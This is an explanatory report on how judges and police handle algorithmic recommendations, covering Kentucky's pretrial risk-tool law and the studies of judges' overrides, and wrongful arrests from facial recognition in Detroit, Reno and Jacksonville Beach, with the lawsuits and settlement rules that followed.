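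The two theories predict different results in Kentucky because judges could already hear the risk level before the law. "Moderate risk, so release is recommended" reveals no more about a defendant than "moderate risk" does. If recommendations affect judges only by giving them information, the law should not have changed their decisions. If recommendations also reduce the blame judges face, judges should have become more lenient toward low- and moderate-risk defendants but not high-risk ones.

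### How much judges' decisions changed

Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, so Albright left those offenses out to keep the mix of cases stable.

| Cases | Rate of release without money bail used for comparison | Estimated increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
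| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | About 50% |
| Just below the high-risk cutoff | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30% to 40% |
| Misdemeanors with a score of zero | 66% | 14 to 15 points | About 22% |

The first row compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing and decisions barely changed. This estimate may be too large, because some judges may not have heard risk levels until the law required it.

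The second row compares defendants just below and just above the cutoff, who are very similar except that a score of 13 brought a recommendation and a score of 14 did not. After the law, those just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges treated "moderate" and "high" risk differently, so the recommendation seems to have added about 6.2 points.

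Albright then estimated how often judges had already been using risk levels before the law. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't, the gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. This suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% could lower the effect of the recommendation from 6.2 points to 4.6. An effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points is a 30% to 40% increase over the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) gives 50% for cases near the cutoff, a figure from an earlier draft of Albright's study.

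The range of 30% to 40% is less certain than it looks, because it was calculated as if each of these gaps were exact. The gaps from before the law are imprecise because they are based on fewer than 12 weeks of data.

The defendants in the third row faced minor charges and had no risk factors, so judges would have learned almost nothing new from hearing "low risk". Judges still became considerably more lenient toward them, which is hard to explain if recommendations only provide information about risk.

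### Whether less blame explains the change

Albright's results are strong evidence that recommendations influence judges in some way besides informing them about defendants. Judges may have expected less blame for following a recommendation, which would fit the results, but Albright did not measure blame, and the direct evidence for this explanation is anecdotal. In New York, judges reportedly told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone, and critics pointed out that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

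Judges may also have become more lenient because they thought they should do what the legislature asked. Or they may have learned from the recommendation how much risk the state was willing to accept, which is information about policy, not about the defendant. Neither explanation requires fear of blame. Comparing judges about to face an election with judges who had just won one could help show whether blame played a part, since it should matter more to the first group.

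The duty to give a reason is another possible cause. It took effect on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants, so neither of Albright's main comparisons can separate their effects. In the example above, suppose that the recommendation had no effect on blame but that giving a reason added 5 units of trouble for the judge. Setting money bail would then involve 10 units of trouble instead of 5, and the judge would set it only when the risk was above 10%, the same threshold as when the blame was halved.

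The recommendation itself seems a likelier cause of most of the change than the requirement to give a reason. Judges could meet that requirement in about a second by saying "flight risk", and the reasons they gave were almost impossible to disprove, because a defendant in jail can't show that they would have come to court. Doctors who had to give reasons for dismissing drug alerts also seem to have overridden them about as often as doctors who did not. Two studies that Albright cites suggest that recommendations can affect decisions by themselves. In one, officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended, and the mistakes changed the sentences judges imposed. In the other, release rates at the US immigration enforcement agency fell by half after its risk tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

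### How often judges still overrode

Even with this increase, Kentucky judges set money bail or ordered detention for more than half of the defendants the law recommended releasing without payment. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, and others almost never did.

The law also had little effect on how many people left jail. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years fell below its old level. This is compatible with Albright's much larger effect, because many defendants who left without paying after the law would previously have paid and left. The Intercept (2020)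 similarly reports a 13-point rise in releases without bail payments in the months after the law.

Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. In 2002 it adopted a statewide tool to identify low-risk, nonviolent offenders who could receive probation or another lighter sentence instead of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median judge gave a lighter sentence to only about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended for one. The share of all eligible offenders who received a lighter sentence went from 34% to 33%.

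Stevenson and Doleac think the way judges keep their jobs helps explain this. Kentucky judges face elections, and Virginia judges need the legislature to reappoint them. Both have reason to fear looking soft on crime, and earlier research found that judges sentence more harshly as an election approaches. A recommendation can protect them politically, but apparently not enough to make most of them follow it. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state introduced a risk tool as part of a wider bail reform. Its judges depend on the governor for their jobs, and the governors at the time supported the reform.

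More recent figures from New York City show how much the override rate depends on the charge. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 court appearances from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended release on recognizance, meaning release on a promise to return, without payment or other conditions, in 88% of cases.

| Place and recommendation | How often judges departed from it |
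|---|---|
| Kentucky, release without money bail | About 63% (median judge) |
| Virginia, lighter sentence instead of jail or prison | About 60% (median judge) |
| New York City, release on recognizance, violent felony | 70% |
| New York City, release on recognizance, nonviolent felony | 49% |
| New York City, release on recognizance, misdemeanor | 17% |

The blame theory predicts this pattern, because a violent crime by someone already facing a violent charge would bring the most criticism. But a judge who cared only about public safety might also be more cautious in those cases.

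In some overrides, New York judges seem to have counted the same facts twice. The tool already accounts for past convictions and unstable housing, but judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation when either was present. The researchers link this pattern to a racial gap. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release for almost the same share of each group, but judges followed the recommendation for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. A judge who wrote "criminal history" as the reason for an override would be giving an accurate reason that the tool had already taken into account.

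Judges also differ widely in how often they follow release recommendations. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organization RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed them less than 40% of the time and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous job and area explained some of this variation, but half of it remained unexplained. The judges most likely to follow the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those least likely to, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate, so the stricter judges' extra detentions apparently did little for public safety.

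### Whether the overrides were right

The most direct test of judges' overrides comes from a large mid-Atlantic city whose risk tool could recommend release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges there between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The 12% isn't comparable with Kentucky's figure because the researchers counted defendants who paid money bail as released.

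The blame theory does not easily explain why judges released defendants in 54% of the cases where the recommendation was to detain. Under that theory, this should be the riskiest choice a judge can make. The recommendation still seems to have had some influence, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where it switched from release to detain, though the risk score that judges saw also rose at that point.

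To assess the overrides, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or face a new arrest. If only 14 of the 80 defendants the algorithm ranked safest would have done so, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. Because the release rates match, the result depends on whom the judge chose to release, not on whether the judge was stricter or more lenient than the algorithm.

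Nobody knows how defendants held in jail would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from the cases of the most lenient judges, who released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The behavior of the defendants they released shows roughly how all defendants below that score would have behaved if released.

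About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a court could not identify the better ones by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants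 in other cases, with no detectable improvement in accuracy. That looks like a reaction to fear, which could have been of blame or of another crime.

One objection is that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict. A judge might release a parent with young children at home, or worry much more about a violent crime than a missed court date. Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. They also found similar results when they looked only at violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

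This answers the objection fairly well for that city, though new arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on where police look. It is less persuasive elsewhere. Virginia's judges were deciding sentences and could legally consider punishment and other aims besides risk, so an override that looks like a bad prediction might be a defensible sentence. No one appears to have tested the Kentucky overrides in a similar way. The recorded reasons can't substitute for such a test, because "flight risk" doesn't show why the judge expected the defendant to flee.

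### A proposal to require written reasons

Smith, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, would require judges to justify in writing every bail ruling except release on recognizance. The justification would have to apply the factors in the state's bail law to the facts of the case. Smith hopes this would make judges think harder and give defendants something specific to challenge.

Smith exempts release to make it the easier choice for a judge who is short of time, so the requirement would depend on what the judge decides, not on whether the judge agrees with a risk tool. A judge would have to write reasons for rejecting a recommendation to release, but also for accepting a recommendation to detain. A judge who rejected a recommendation to detain and released the defendant unconditionally would not have to write any. The rule could therefore discourage overrides that keep people in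 jail and encourage overrides that release them.

In Albright's model, having to write a reason makes setting money bail more work, so it should make judges more lenient. The extra work would matter least when the judge has most to lose from a mistake, as with written reasons for overriding AI. Smith also expects the rule to matter less in serious cases, partly because judges can point to the severity of the charge.

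Courts have objected to the workload. In a case about Harris County, Texas, a federal appeals court rejected a requirement that judges give written reasons, which it thought would demand 50,000 opinions a year. At ten minutes each, those would take more than 8,000 hours, about what four full-time judges work in a year. Smith accepts that the burden is real, but argues that if courts are too busy to explain why they jail people, the system is prosecuting too many people. A more immediate danger is that defendants could wait in jail while judges write, so Smith suggests releasing them automatically if the judge misses a deadline, such as 48 hours after arrest.

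Smith also recognizes that judges might ignore the rule or write boilerplate, as they did in Kentucky. In research Smith cites, federal judges made the findings required by one securities law in only about 13.5% of cases. There is some encouraging evidence from Illinois, which abolished cash bail in 2023 and now requires judges who detain someone to explain in writing, with specific facts, why milder conditions wouldn't work. The median hearing has lengthened from 4 minutes to 16, and judges have begun giving more detailed explanations. But Illinois changed its whole bail system at once, so the writing requirement may not have caused these changes.

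Under Smith's strictest safeguard, a second judge would review the decision using only the first judge's written reasons, and would have to release the defendant if those reasons were inadequate. This would give judges a stronger incentive to explain their decisions carefully, since "flight risk" alone would no longer be enough to keep someone in jail. But a defendant could also be released because the first judge wrote a hurried note, even if that judge had good reason to detain them.

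## Detroit's rule that detectives must document evidence beyond a face match

Smith's proposal would make jailing someone more work for a judge than releasing them. In 2024 Detroit agreed to a similar rule for arrests that begin with facial recognition. Before seeking an arrest warrant, a detective must document evidence against the suspect other than the face match. A detective who drops the match doesn't have to explain why. The city accepted this rule to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had jailed for about 30 hours over a theft he did not commit.

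### How a photo lineup can seem to confirm a false match

The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), by a civil rights group that also represented Williams, describes how a face search works. A police analyst starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into a numerical code and compares it with codes made from pictures of known people, such as arrest photos. It then lists the most similar faces, with a score for each. The right person may be anywhere on the list, but can't be on it if the database has no picture of them. The analyst picks one candidate, whom the police call an investigative lead. A detective who drops the lead is overriding the system's recommendation, although by then an analyst has endorsed it too.

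The detective may instead show a witness a photo lineup containing the lead and five other people. If the witness picks the lead, that pick may not be independent of the face match, because the software chose the lead for looking like the culprit and the witness may have done the same. The other five, whom an officer chose by hand, will usually look less like the culprit. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* calls this a "rigged lineup."

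A lineup is much weaker evidence than it looks when a face search supplied the suspect. Suppose, as an invented example, that police hold lineups for 200 suspects, of whom 100 are guilty, and witnesses pick out 70 of the guilty ones. If the 100 innocent suspects came from anonymous tips and bear no special resemblance to the culprits, witnesses might pick out 10 of them, so 70 of the 80 identified suspects (88%) would be guilty. If a face search supplied the innocent suspects, they would look more like the culprits. Witnesses might then pick out 50 of them, and only 70 of the 120 identified suspects (58%) would be guilty. The lineup would still have some value, because a witness can fail to pick the suspect.

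### When officers and cities are liable

Section 1983, a federal law, lets people sue police officers who violate their constitutional rights. In *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a ruling on another false match in Detroit, Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained how the law applies to wrongful arrests. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. That takes more than suspicion, but much less evidence than a conviction.

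An officer who gets a warrant from a magistrate usually has a complete defense. The person arrested can overcome it by showing that the officer deliberately or recklessly made false statements or left out important facts when requesting the warrant. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The judge then corrects the request and decides whether it would still have shown probable cause.

An officer who violated the Constitution may still have qualified immunity, because a plaintiff usually needs an earlier case with similar facts to show that the law was clearly established. The first people police wrongly arrest using a new technology will therefore struggle to win damages from the officer.

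Cities do not have qualified immunity, but they are not liable just because they employ an officer who violated someone's rights. The person suing must show that the city's own policy, an accepted custom or a failure to train its officers caused the violation. A failure to train counts only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which is hard to prove.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* reports that police jailed Michael Oliver for more than two days in 2019 after a face search on a distorted still of a man snatching a phone. Oliver sued the detective, Donald Bussa, for arresting him without probable cause, and the city for inadequate policies and training. Both defendants argued that a state court had already ruled against Oliver on probable cause, and that an eyewitness's identification was enough to establish it. They withdrew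 their request for a ruling in March 2024, during settlement talks, and Oliver received $110,000. The federal court therefore never decided whether the identification established probable cause.

### Robert Williams and the chances to reject the match

Bussa was also the detective in Williams's case, which began with the theft of watches from a Detroit store in October 2018. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), written by Williams's lawyers, describes at least six points at which someone could have rejected the match. These remain allegations because the city settled without admitting liability.

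| Stage | Who could have rejected the match | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the picture | The detective or the analyst | The video was dark, a hat obscured the thief's face, and he never looked into the camera |
| Reading the search result | The analyst or Bussa | The software matched an expired driver's license photo of Williams, but not his current one |
| Checking the suspect | Bussa | Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time, but Bussa didn't check where he had been |
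| Comparing other thefts | Bussa | He thought the thief had also stolen from other stores, and a license plate linked to that thief had no connection to Williams |
| Holding the lineup | Bussa or the person viewing it | The viewer was a security consultant who had not been in the store and had only watched the same video |
| Approving the warrant | The magistrate | The request left out most of these problems |

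The lineup could add almost no evidence to the face match. The consultant had never seen the thief in person and already knew that facial recognition had produced a lead. Bussa stood a few feet away while the consultant compared the six photos with a still from the video. This repeated the comparison of poor footage with a photo of Williams, this time by someone with less training than the analyst.

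Bussa's warrant request mentioned the face match and the consultant's identification, but not that the consultant had never seen the thief and knew about the match. It also left out the quality of the picture, the failure to match Williams's current driver's license and the unconnected license plate. The magistrate therefore saw what looked like a computer match confirmed by a witness. Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020.

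James Craig, the police chief at the time, later called the investigation "sloppy" and said that facial recognition used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. That figure seems to have been a rough impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that the department's leaders knew a match needed checking. Detectives had little guidance on how to check one. The department said in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that general policies on technology, identification and arrests applied when officers arrested Williams, and that it wrote a specific policy on facial recognition afterwards.

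### What the settlement requires

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The other terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The court can enforce them for four years from June 28, 2024, during which the city may not weaken the new protections.

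Detectives may no longer request a warrant based only on a face match, or on a face match and a lineup. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA, phone records or a timeline of the suspect's movements. They must record what further investigation they did, and get written approval from both their commanding officer and the commander of Investigative Operations. They must also attach a report on the face search to the warrant request. The report must disclose anything about the picture that makes the match less reliable, and how many other photos of the same person were in the database. A magistrate who read such a report in Williams's case could have learned about the newer license photo.

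The settlement also changes the lineup itself:

- A supervisor must first confirm that there is independent evidence against the suspect.
- Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the lineup.
- The officer running it must not know which person is the suspect, and must show the photos one at a time.
- Nobody may tell the witness about the face search.
- The witness must record how confident they are.

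A Detroit detective must document other evidence before acting on a face match, while most clinical systems require documentation for overriding a recommendation. A doctor can follow a drug alert without explanation but often has to give a reason for overriding it, and the hospital in Shenzhen treats AI diagnoses the same way. The Detroit rule is also a hard stop, because the detective can't proceed until two commanders approve. It requires more than the EU's two-person check, under which both people could approve a match by looking at the same two faces.

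The hard stop probably matters more than the written documentation, as the simple model of the choice illustrates. Suppose a detective counts a wrongful arrest as a loss of only 20 units, because the warrant and qualified immunity offer protection, and dropping a correct lead as a loss of 60, because the crime goes unsolved. The detective would drop a lead only if the chance that it was wrong exceeded 75%. If finding and recording other evidence took 40 units of effort, that threshold would fall to 25%. But for a murder, where dropping a correct lead might be a loss of 500, the same effort would lower the threshold only from 96% to 88%. The settlement allows face searches only for violent crimes and serious home invasions, where extra work should deter detectives least, so the rule depends on commanders refusing to approve weak requests.

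The form gives commanders little to judge by. Its section on further investigation consists of checkboxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint match, several kinds of phone and social media records, and witness statements, plus three lines marked "other." A detective could tick "witness statements" when the only statement came from a lineup, even though the rule doesn't allow that to count. The checklist resembles the menus of override reasons that doctors click through, but its answers are easier to check. A commander can ask to see the DNA result, while a pharmacist can't easily tell whether a doctor who chose "will monitor" will do so.

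Every box on that list is for evidence against the suspect. A detective looking for phone records may well discover that the suspect was elsewhere, but the form has no box for reporting a mismatch in height, age or tattoos.

The directive classes any violation as major misconduct, for which the penalty is dismissal. A detective might fear dismissal more than a lawsuit, since the city is paying Williams. But commanders may hesitate to enforce such a severe penalty, especially against a detective who arrested the right person.

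### Why Porcha Woodruff lost her lawsuit

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, before most of these rules existed. The court's 2025 ruling on her lawsuit describes the investigation. A man reported that he had spent several hours with a woman he didn't know, and that an acquaintance of hers had then stolen his car at gunpoint. The next day, a gas station camera recorded a woman returning his phone. A face search on a still from that video listed 73 people, and an analyst chose Woodruff. A second analyst and a manager approved the choice. The victim then picked Woodruff from a photo lineup that used an eight-year-old picture of her.

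LaShauntia Oliver, the detective on the case (not to be confused with Michael Oliver), requested a warrant the next day. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it. At least six people besides the detective had now approved the match or the warrant, but none seems to have added evidence about whether Woodruff was the woman in the video.

Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her, and the woman in the video was not. The detective saw at once that she had the wrong person. She told her superiors, tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate at Woodruff's first hearing. But the warrant was valid, and only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss it. Woodruff had contractions in custody. After the police released her at 7 p.m., she went to a hospital and stayed until about 3 a.m. The charges remained for another 19 days. The detective could have dropped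 the match by herself before requesting the warrant, but afterwards she needed someone else's permission, much as nurses at UC Davis needed a doctor's.

Woodruff sued the detective and the city. In November 2024 both sides agreed to drop the city from the case, so the court never ruled on the city's policies or training. In August 2025 Judge Levy ruled for the detective without a trial. She called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but found that Woodruff's arguments failed under current law.

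Woodruff argued that the detective could have cleared her by driving fifteen minutes to her house and seeing that she was pregnant. The judge replied that Woodruff had cited no applicable law requiring an officer to investigate further when the officer knows of no evidence that the suspect is innocent. A court deciding whether a warrant request showed probable cause looks only at what is in the request, not at what the officer might have found.

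Woodruff also argued that the detective had left out three important facts. The judge's answers depended heavily on what the detective knew at the time.

| Fact missing from the warrant request | Did the detective know it? | The judge's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Woodruff was eight months pregnant | No sign that she did | Not a deliberate or reckless omission |
| The lineup photo was eight years old | No sign that she did, as a colleague had prepared the lineup | Not deliberate or reckless, and not shown to be important |
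| Woodruff had a tattoo on her upper right arm | It was in a criminal record she had reviewed, and she had seen no tattoo in the video | Possibly negligent, but not reckless or important enough |

The tattoo was Woodruff's best argument, because the detective had the evidence in front of her. It was a large rose, but the record didn't describe it, and the judge reasoned that it might have been small, faded, removed or out of the camera's view. The judge thought mentioning the discrepancy might have been "a best practice," but the law did not require it.

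Another lead pointed away from Woodruff. The victim had said the woman was called Trinidad, and the man police caught driving the stolen car also called her that and said he was her Facebook friend. Woodruff didn't include this lead in her list of omissions, so the judge did not consider whether the magistrate should have known about it.

The judge also left open whether the face search had tainted the lineup. The ACLU had argued in its brief that it did, but Woodruff's side expressly declined to adopt that argument, and courts generally decide only the arguments the parties make. The judge still found the ACLU's points about the technology's limits compelling, and she quoted James White, who had become police chief, accepting that putting the person who looks most like the suspect into a lineup can taint it. She added in a footnote that the detective would probably have had qualified immunity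 even if the tainted lineup had left her without probable cause, because no earlier case had warned officers about this problem.

### An incentive not to look further

On this reasoning, an officer can be legally safer knowing less. The detective did not visit Woodruff's house, so she had nothing to disclose. If she had visited, she would have had to drop the request or tell the magistrate about the pregnancy, and she could have lost the lawsuit if she had hidden it. The judge contrasted her with an officer in an earlier case who lost qualified immunity after ignoring plain evidence of innocence. Officers who already have contrary evidence, as in the later arrests of Jason Killinger in Reno and Robert Dillon in Jacksonville Beach, may be more exposed to liability.

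The incentive affects only officers who want to go ahead with an arrest, since an officer who finds contrary evidence and drops the case can't be liable for an arrest that never happens. Most officers presumably also want to arrest the right person. Nothing in the ruling suggests that this detective deliberately avoided looking for contrary evidence, and she tried to undo the arrest as soon as she saw Woodruff.

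Detroit's rule works against this incentive, because a detective who does no further work can't get the two approvals. The rule would have blocked the request in Woodruff's case, which relied on a face match and a lineup to identify her. But it binds only Detroit's police. A detective who broke it could lose their job and still defeat a federal lawsuit, because violating a department's policy doesn't by itself violate the Constitution.

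Woodruff's lawyer said they planned to appeal the August 2025 ruling, according to Insurance Journal (2025). As of late 2026, there appears to be no appeal decision. An April 2026 court brief from the NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defense lawyers, listed the ruling without mentioning an appeal.

A newer ruling may make it harder for officers to rely on a match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky refused in November to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a bad check. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." He also denied the detective qualified immunity at this early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

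Kentucky and Michigan are in the same federal appeals circuit, so future plaintiffs in Detroit could cite this decision as a warning to officers. But Osorio accuses the detective of relying solely on the match. Woodruff's case left open the harder question of whether a lineup built around the match counts as corroboration. If it does, an officer could meet the Kentucky standard with the same kind of evidence that misled the police in Detroit.

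### Whether the rule has prevented wrongful arrests

No study appears to have measured whether Detroit's rule has changed how often detectives drop face matches, or whether the matches they drop are incorrect. The evidence that warnings alone fail is stronger. Police departments have long warned officers that a match is not a positive identification, but the ACLU of Maryland notes that in most known wrongful arrests, the police received such a warning and made the arrest anyway. This supports requiring specific evidence instead of another warning, though it doesn't show that Detroit's rule works.

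Counting wrongful arrests won't soon reveal whether the rule prevents them. Woodruff was the third person to report one in Detroit and the sixth in the country, according to the ACLU of Michigan. By June 2026 the national total had passed a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Detroit's three cases between early 2017 and August 2023 average about one every two years, so even if the rule had no effect, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of no new case in the two and a half years since the settlement. Many cases may also never become known, because police often don't tell defendants that they used facial recognition. Detroit must now give its search reports to prosecutors whenever they file charges, so the number of known cases could rise even if wrongful arrests become rarer.

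Fortune (2024) reports that White had already announced in August 2023 that police would need other evidence that a suspect had the means and opportunity to commit the crime. Comparing arrests before and after the settlement would therefore miss part of the change.

The audit should be more informative. The police had 180 days, until about the end of 2024, to review every arrest and warrant from February 2017 to August 2023 that followed a face match. They had to record whether independent evidence supported each one and tell prosecutors about those without it. The results would show how often detectives relied on a match alone, or on a match and a lineup, before the rule. But the settlement doesn't require the police to publish them, and the audit doesn't cover arrests made under the new rule.

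The police must also give their civilian oversight board weekly figures on how many face searches they ran, for which crimes, and how many produced a lead. These figures don't show what detectives did with the leads. In the invented lineup example, witnesses identified 70 guilty and 50 innocent suspects after face searches. Suppose detectives could find independent evidence against 55 of the guilty and 2 of the innocent. Under the rule, they would drop the other 63 cases. That would spare 48 innocent people from arrest and leave 15 guilty people free, at least for a while, but it wouldn't change the weekly figures.

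To judge the rule, the board would need to know how many leads became warrant requests, how many requests commanders refused, and what later evidence showed about the suspects in dropped cases. The police could easily count the refusals, because commanders must tick "approved" or "denied" on the form. But a detective who drops a lead before asking for approval leaves no such record, and dropping leads this way may be the most common kind of override if the rule is working well.

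## Arrests in Reno and Jacksonville Beach despite contrary evidence

The detective who requested Porcha Woodruff's arrest apparently didn't know that Woodruff was pregnant. Police in Reno, Nevada, and Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had more evidence against a face match but made arrests anyway. The resulting lawsuits test whether anyone is liable for disregarding such evidence.

### A "100% match" at a Reno casino

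Jason Killinger, a UPS truck driver, was leaving the Peppermill casino early on September 17, 2023, when a security guard called him Mike. The casino's facial recognition software had matched him to a man banned months earlier for sleeping on the premises. According to *Jason Killinger v. Reno Police Officer R. Jager*, the complaint his lawyer filed (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), Killinger showed his driver's license, and the guard apologized and backed off. The guard had in effect overridden the software, but moments later other guards handcuffed Killinger.

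Officer Richard Jager's body camera recorded the guards telling him that the match was 100%. Jager checked both men's licenses with his department and learned that both were valid and that neither man had ever been arrested. According to the complaint, the other man was five years older and 50 pounds lighter than Killinger, with eyes of a different color. Killinger had the casino's player's card in his pocket, and a pay stub and vehicle registration in his car. The complaint alleges that Jager refused to look at any identification beyond the license.

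Jager considered the correct explanation. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes him telling Killinger that he might have a "doppelgänger". But Jager told his supervisor he doubted it "because their software is pretty cool", and guessed that a "hookup" at the motor vehicle department had supplied Killinger with a second license. The supervisor told Jager to arrest Killinger so that the jail could check his fingerprints.

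The valid license should have been much stronger evidence than the match. Suppose 99% of the casino's alerts were correct, but only one returning trespasser in 1,000 could produce a genuine license in someone else's name. Almost every innocent lookalike would have one in their own name. Once Jager had confirmed the license, the chance that the match was correct would have fallen from 99% to about 9%.

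The fingerprints proved that Killinger was who he said he was. The Reno police obtained this evidence by arresting him, whereas Detroit's rule requires independent evidence before an arrest. The complaint alleges that the case then continued under Killinger's real name, although the casino had never banned anyone of that name. The charge was eventually dismissed.

The complaint also alleges that Jager misstated the evidence in the arrest report by writing that Killinger had produced "conflicting" identification and had "no documentation" to support his identity, when every document Killinger had was in his own name. No court appears to have decided whether those statements were deliberately false.

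### What the officer said about training and custom

Jager testified on January 22, 2026. According to Killinger's amended complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager took full responsibility and agreed that a match needed corroboration and that there had been none. He also said the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification. He had reportedly made such arrests up to hundreds of times. The lawsuit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests across the department.

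This Is Reno's *AI facial-recognition lawsuit* (2026) reports that Jager apologized to Killinger and said he had received no training on arrests based on facial recognition. In September 2025, two years after the arrest and less than two months after Killinger sued, the department held a training session and told officers that a match alone is not probable cause. Jager has since attended training and said he would not make the same decision again.

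Jager's testimony suggests that ignorance contributed to the arrest. An officer who believes that a match is enough has no reason to fear a lawsuit for relying on one. Jager had an interest in blaming the department's customs, but filings by the city's lawyers partly support his account. They suggest that police considered the casino's software so reliable that they asked the Peppermill to help identify suspects.

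### Immunity for the officer, a lawsuit against the city

Killinger first sued only Jager. He later asked to add a claim that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment and to name the city as a defendant. In late March 2026, Judge Miranda Du allowed him to sue the city over its training practices. But Our Town Reno reports that she found Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest. The claims against Jager for malicious prosecution, fabrication of evidence and excessive force continued.

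The ruling gives officers more reason to worry about what they write in the arrest report than about the arrest itself. Jager can't owe damages for trusting the match, but he may owe them if a jury finds that he invented evidence to justify trusting it. An accurate report would have included the valid license and the lack of corroboration, which might have led a prosecutor to drop the case sooner.

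The supervisor's instruction to make the arrest probably also affected Jager's choice. Suppose, in the simple model, that before the phone call Jager counted a wrongful arrest as a loss of 30 units and releasing a real trespasser as a loss of 10. He would release Killinger if the chance that the match was wrong exceeded 25%. After the call, he could share the blame for a mistaken arrest, but releasing Killinger would mean defying an order. If the loss from a wrongful arrest fell to 10 and the loss from releasing a real trespasser rose to 30, the threshold would rise to 75%. An officer who thought the match was as likely to be wrong as right would release Killinger before the call and arrest him after it.

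The supervisor had little reason to be careful either. He hadn't seen the license and relied on Jager's account, including the guess about a hookup. Each could blame the other, and neither the original complaint nor the accounts of the March ruling list the supervisor as a defendant.

The city has the strongest financial reason to change its practices, because it has no immunity. But Killinger still has to prove that the city's failure to train officers amounted to deliberate indifference. Jager's testimony about hundreds of similar arrests could help by showing that the practice was routine. The city could reply that if nobody complained about those arrests, it had no warning of a problem.

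If a city trains its officers not to rely on a match alone, the next person in Killinger's position could find it harder to sue the city for failing to train them. That person might not find it much easier to sue the officer, because an officer doesn't lose immunity just by breaking a department's rule.

The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, took up Killinger's cause in September (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). By October, the city's liability depended on training, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026). No later ruling appears to have settled that question.

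### A "93% match" 300 miles away

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, sued in June 2026 over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. His allegations are in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on them yet.

The complaint alleges that the face search used photographs an officer took of a computer screen showing the security video. The suspect's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search in December 2023, and lead investigator Scott O'Connell's notes record the result as a "93% match on facial features".

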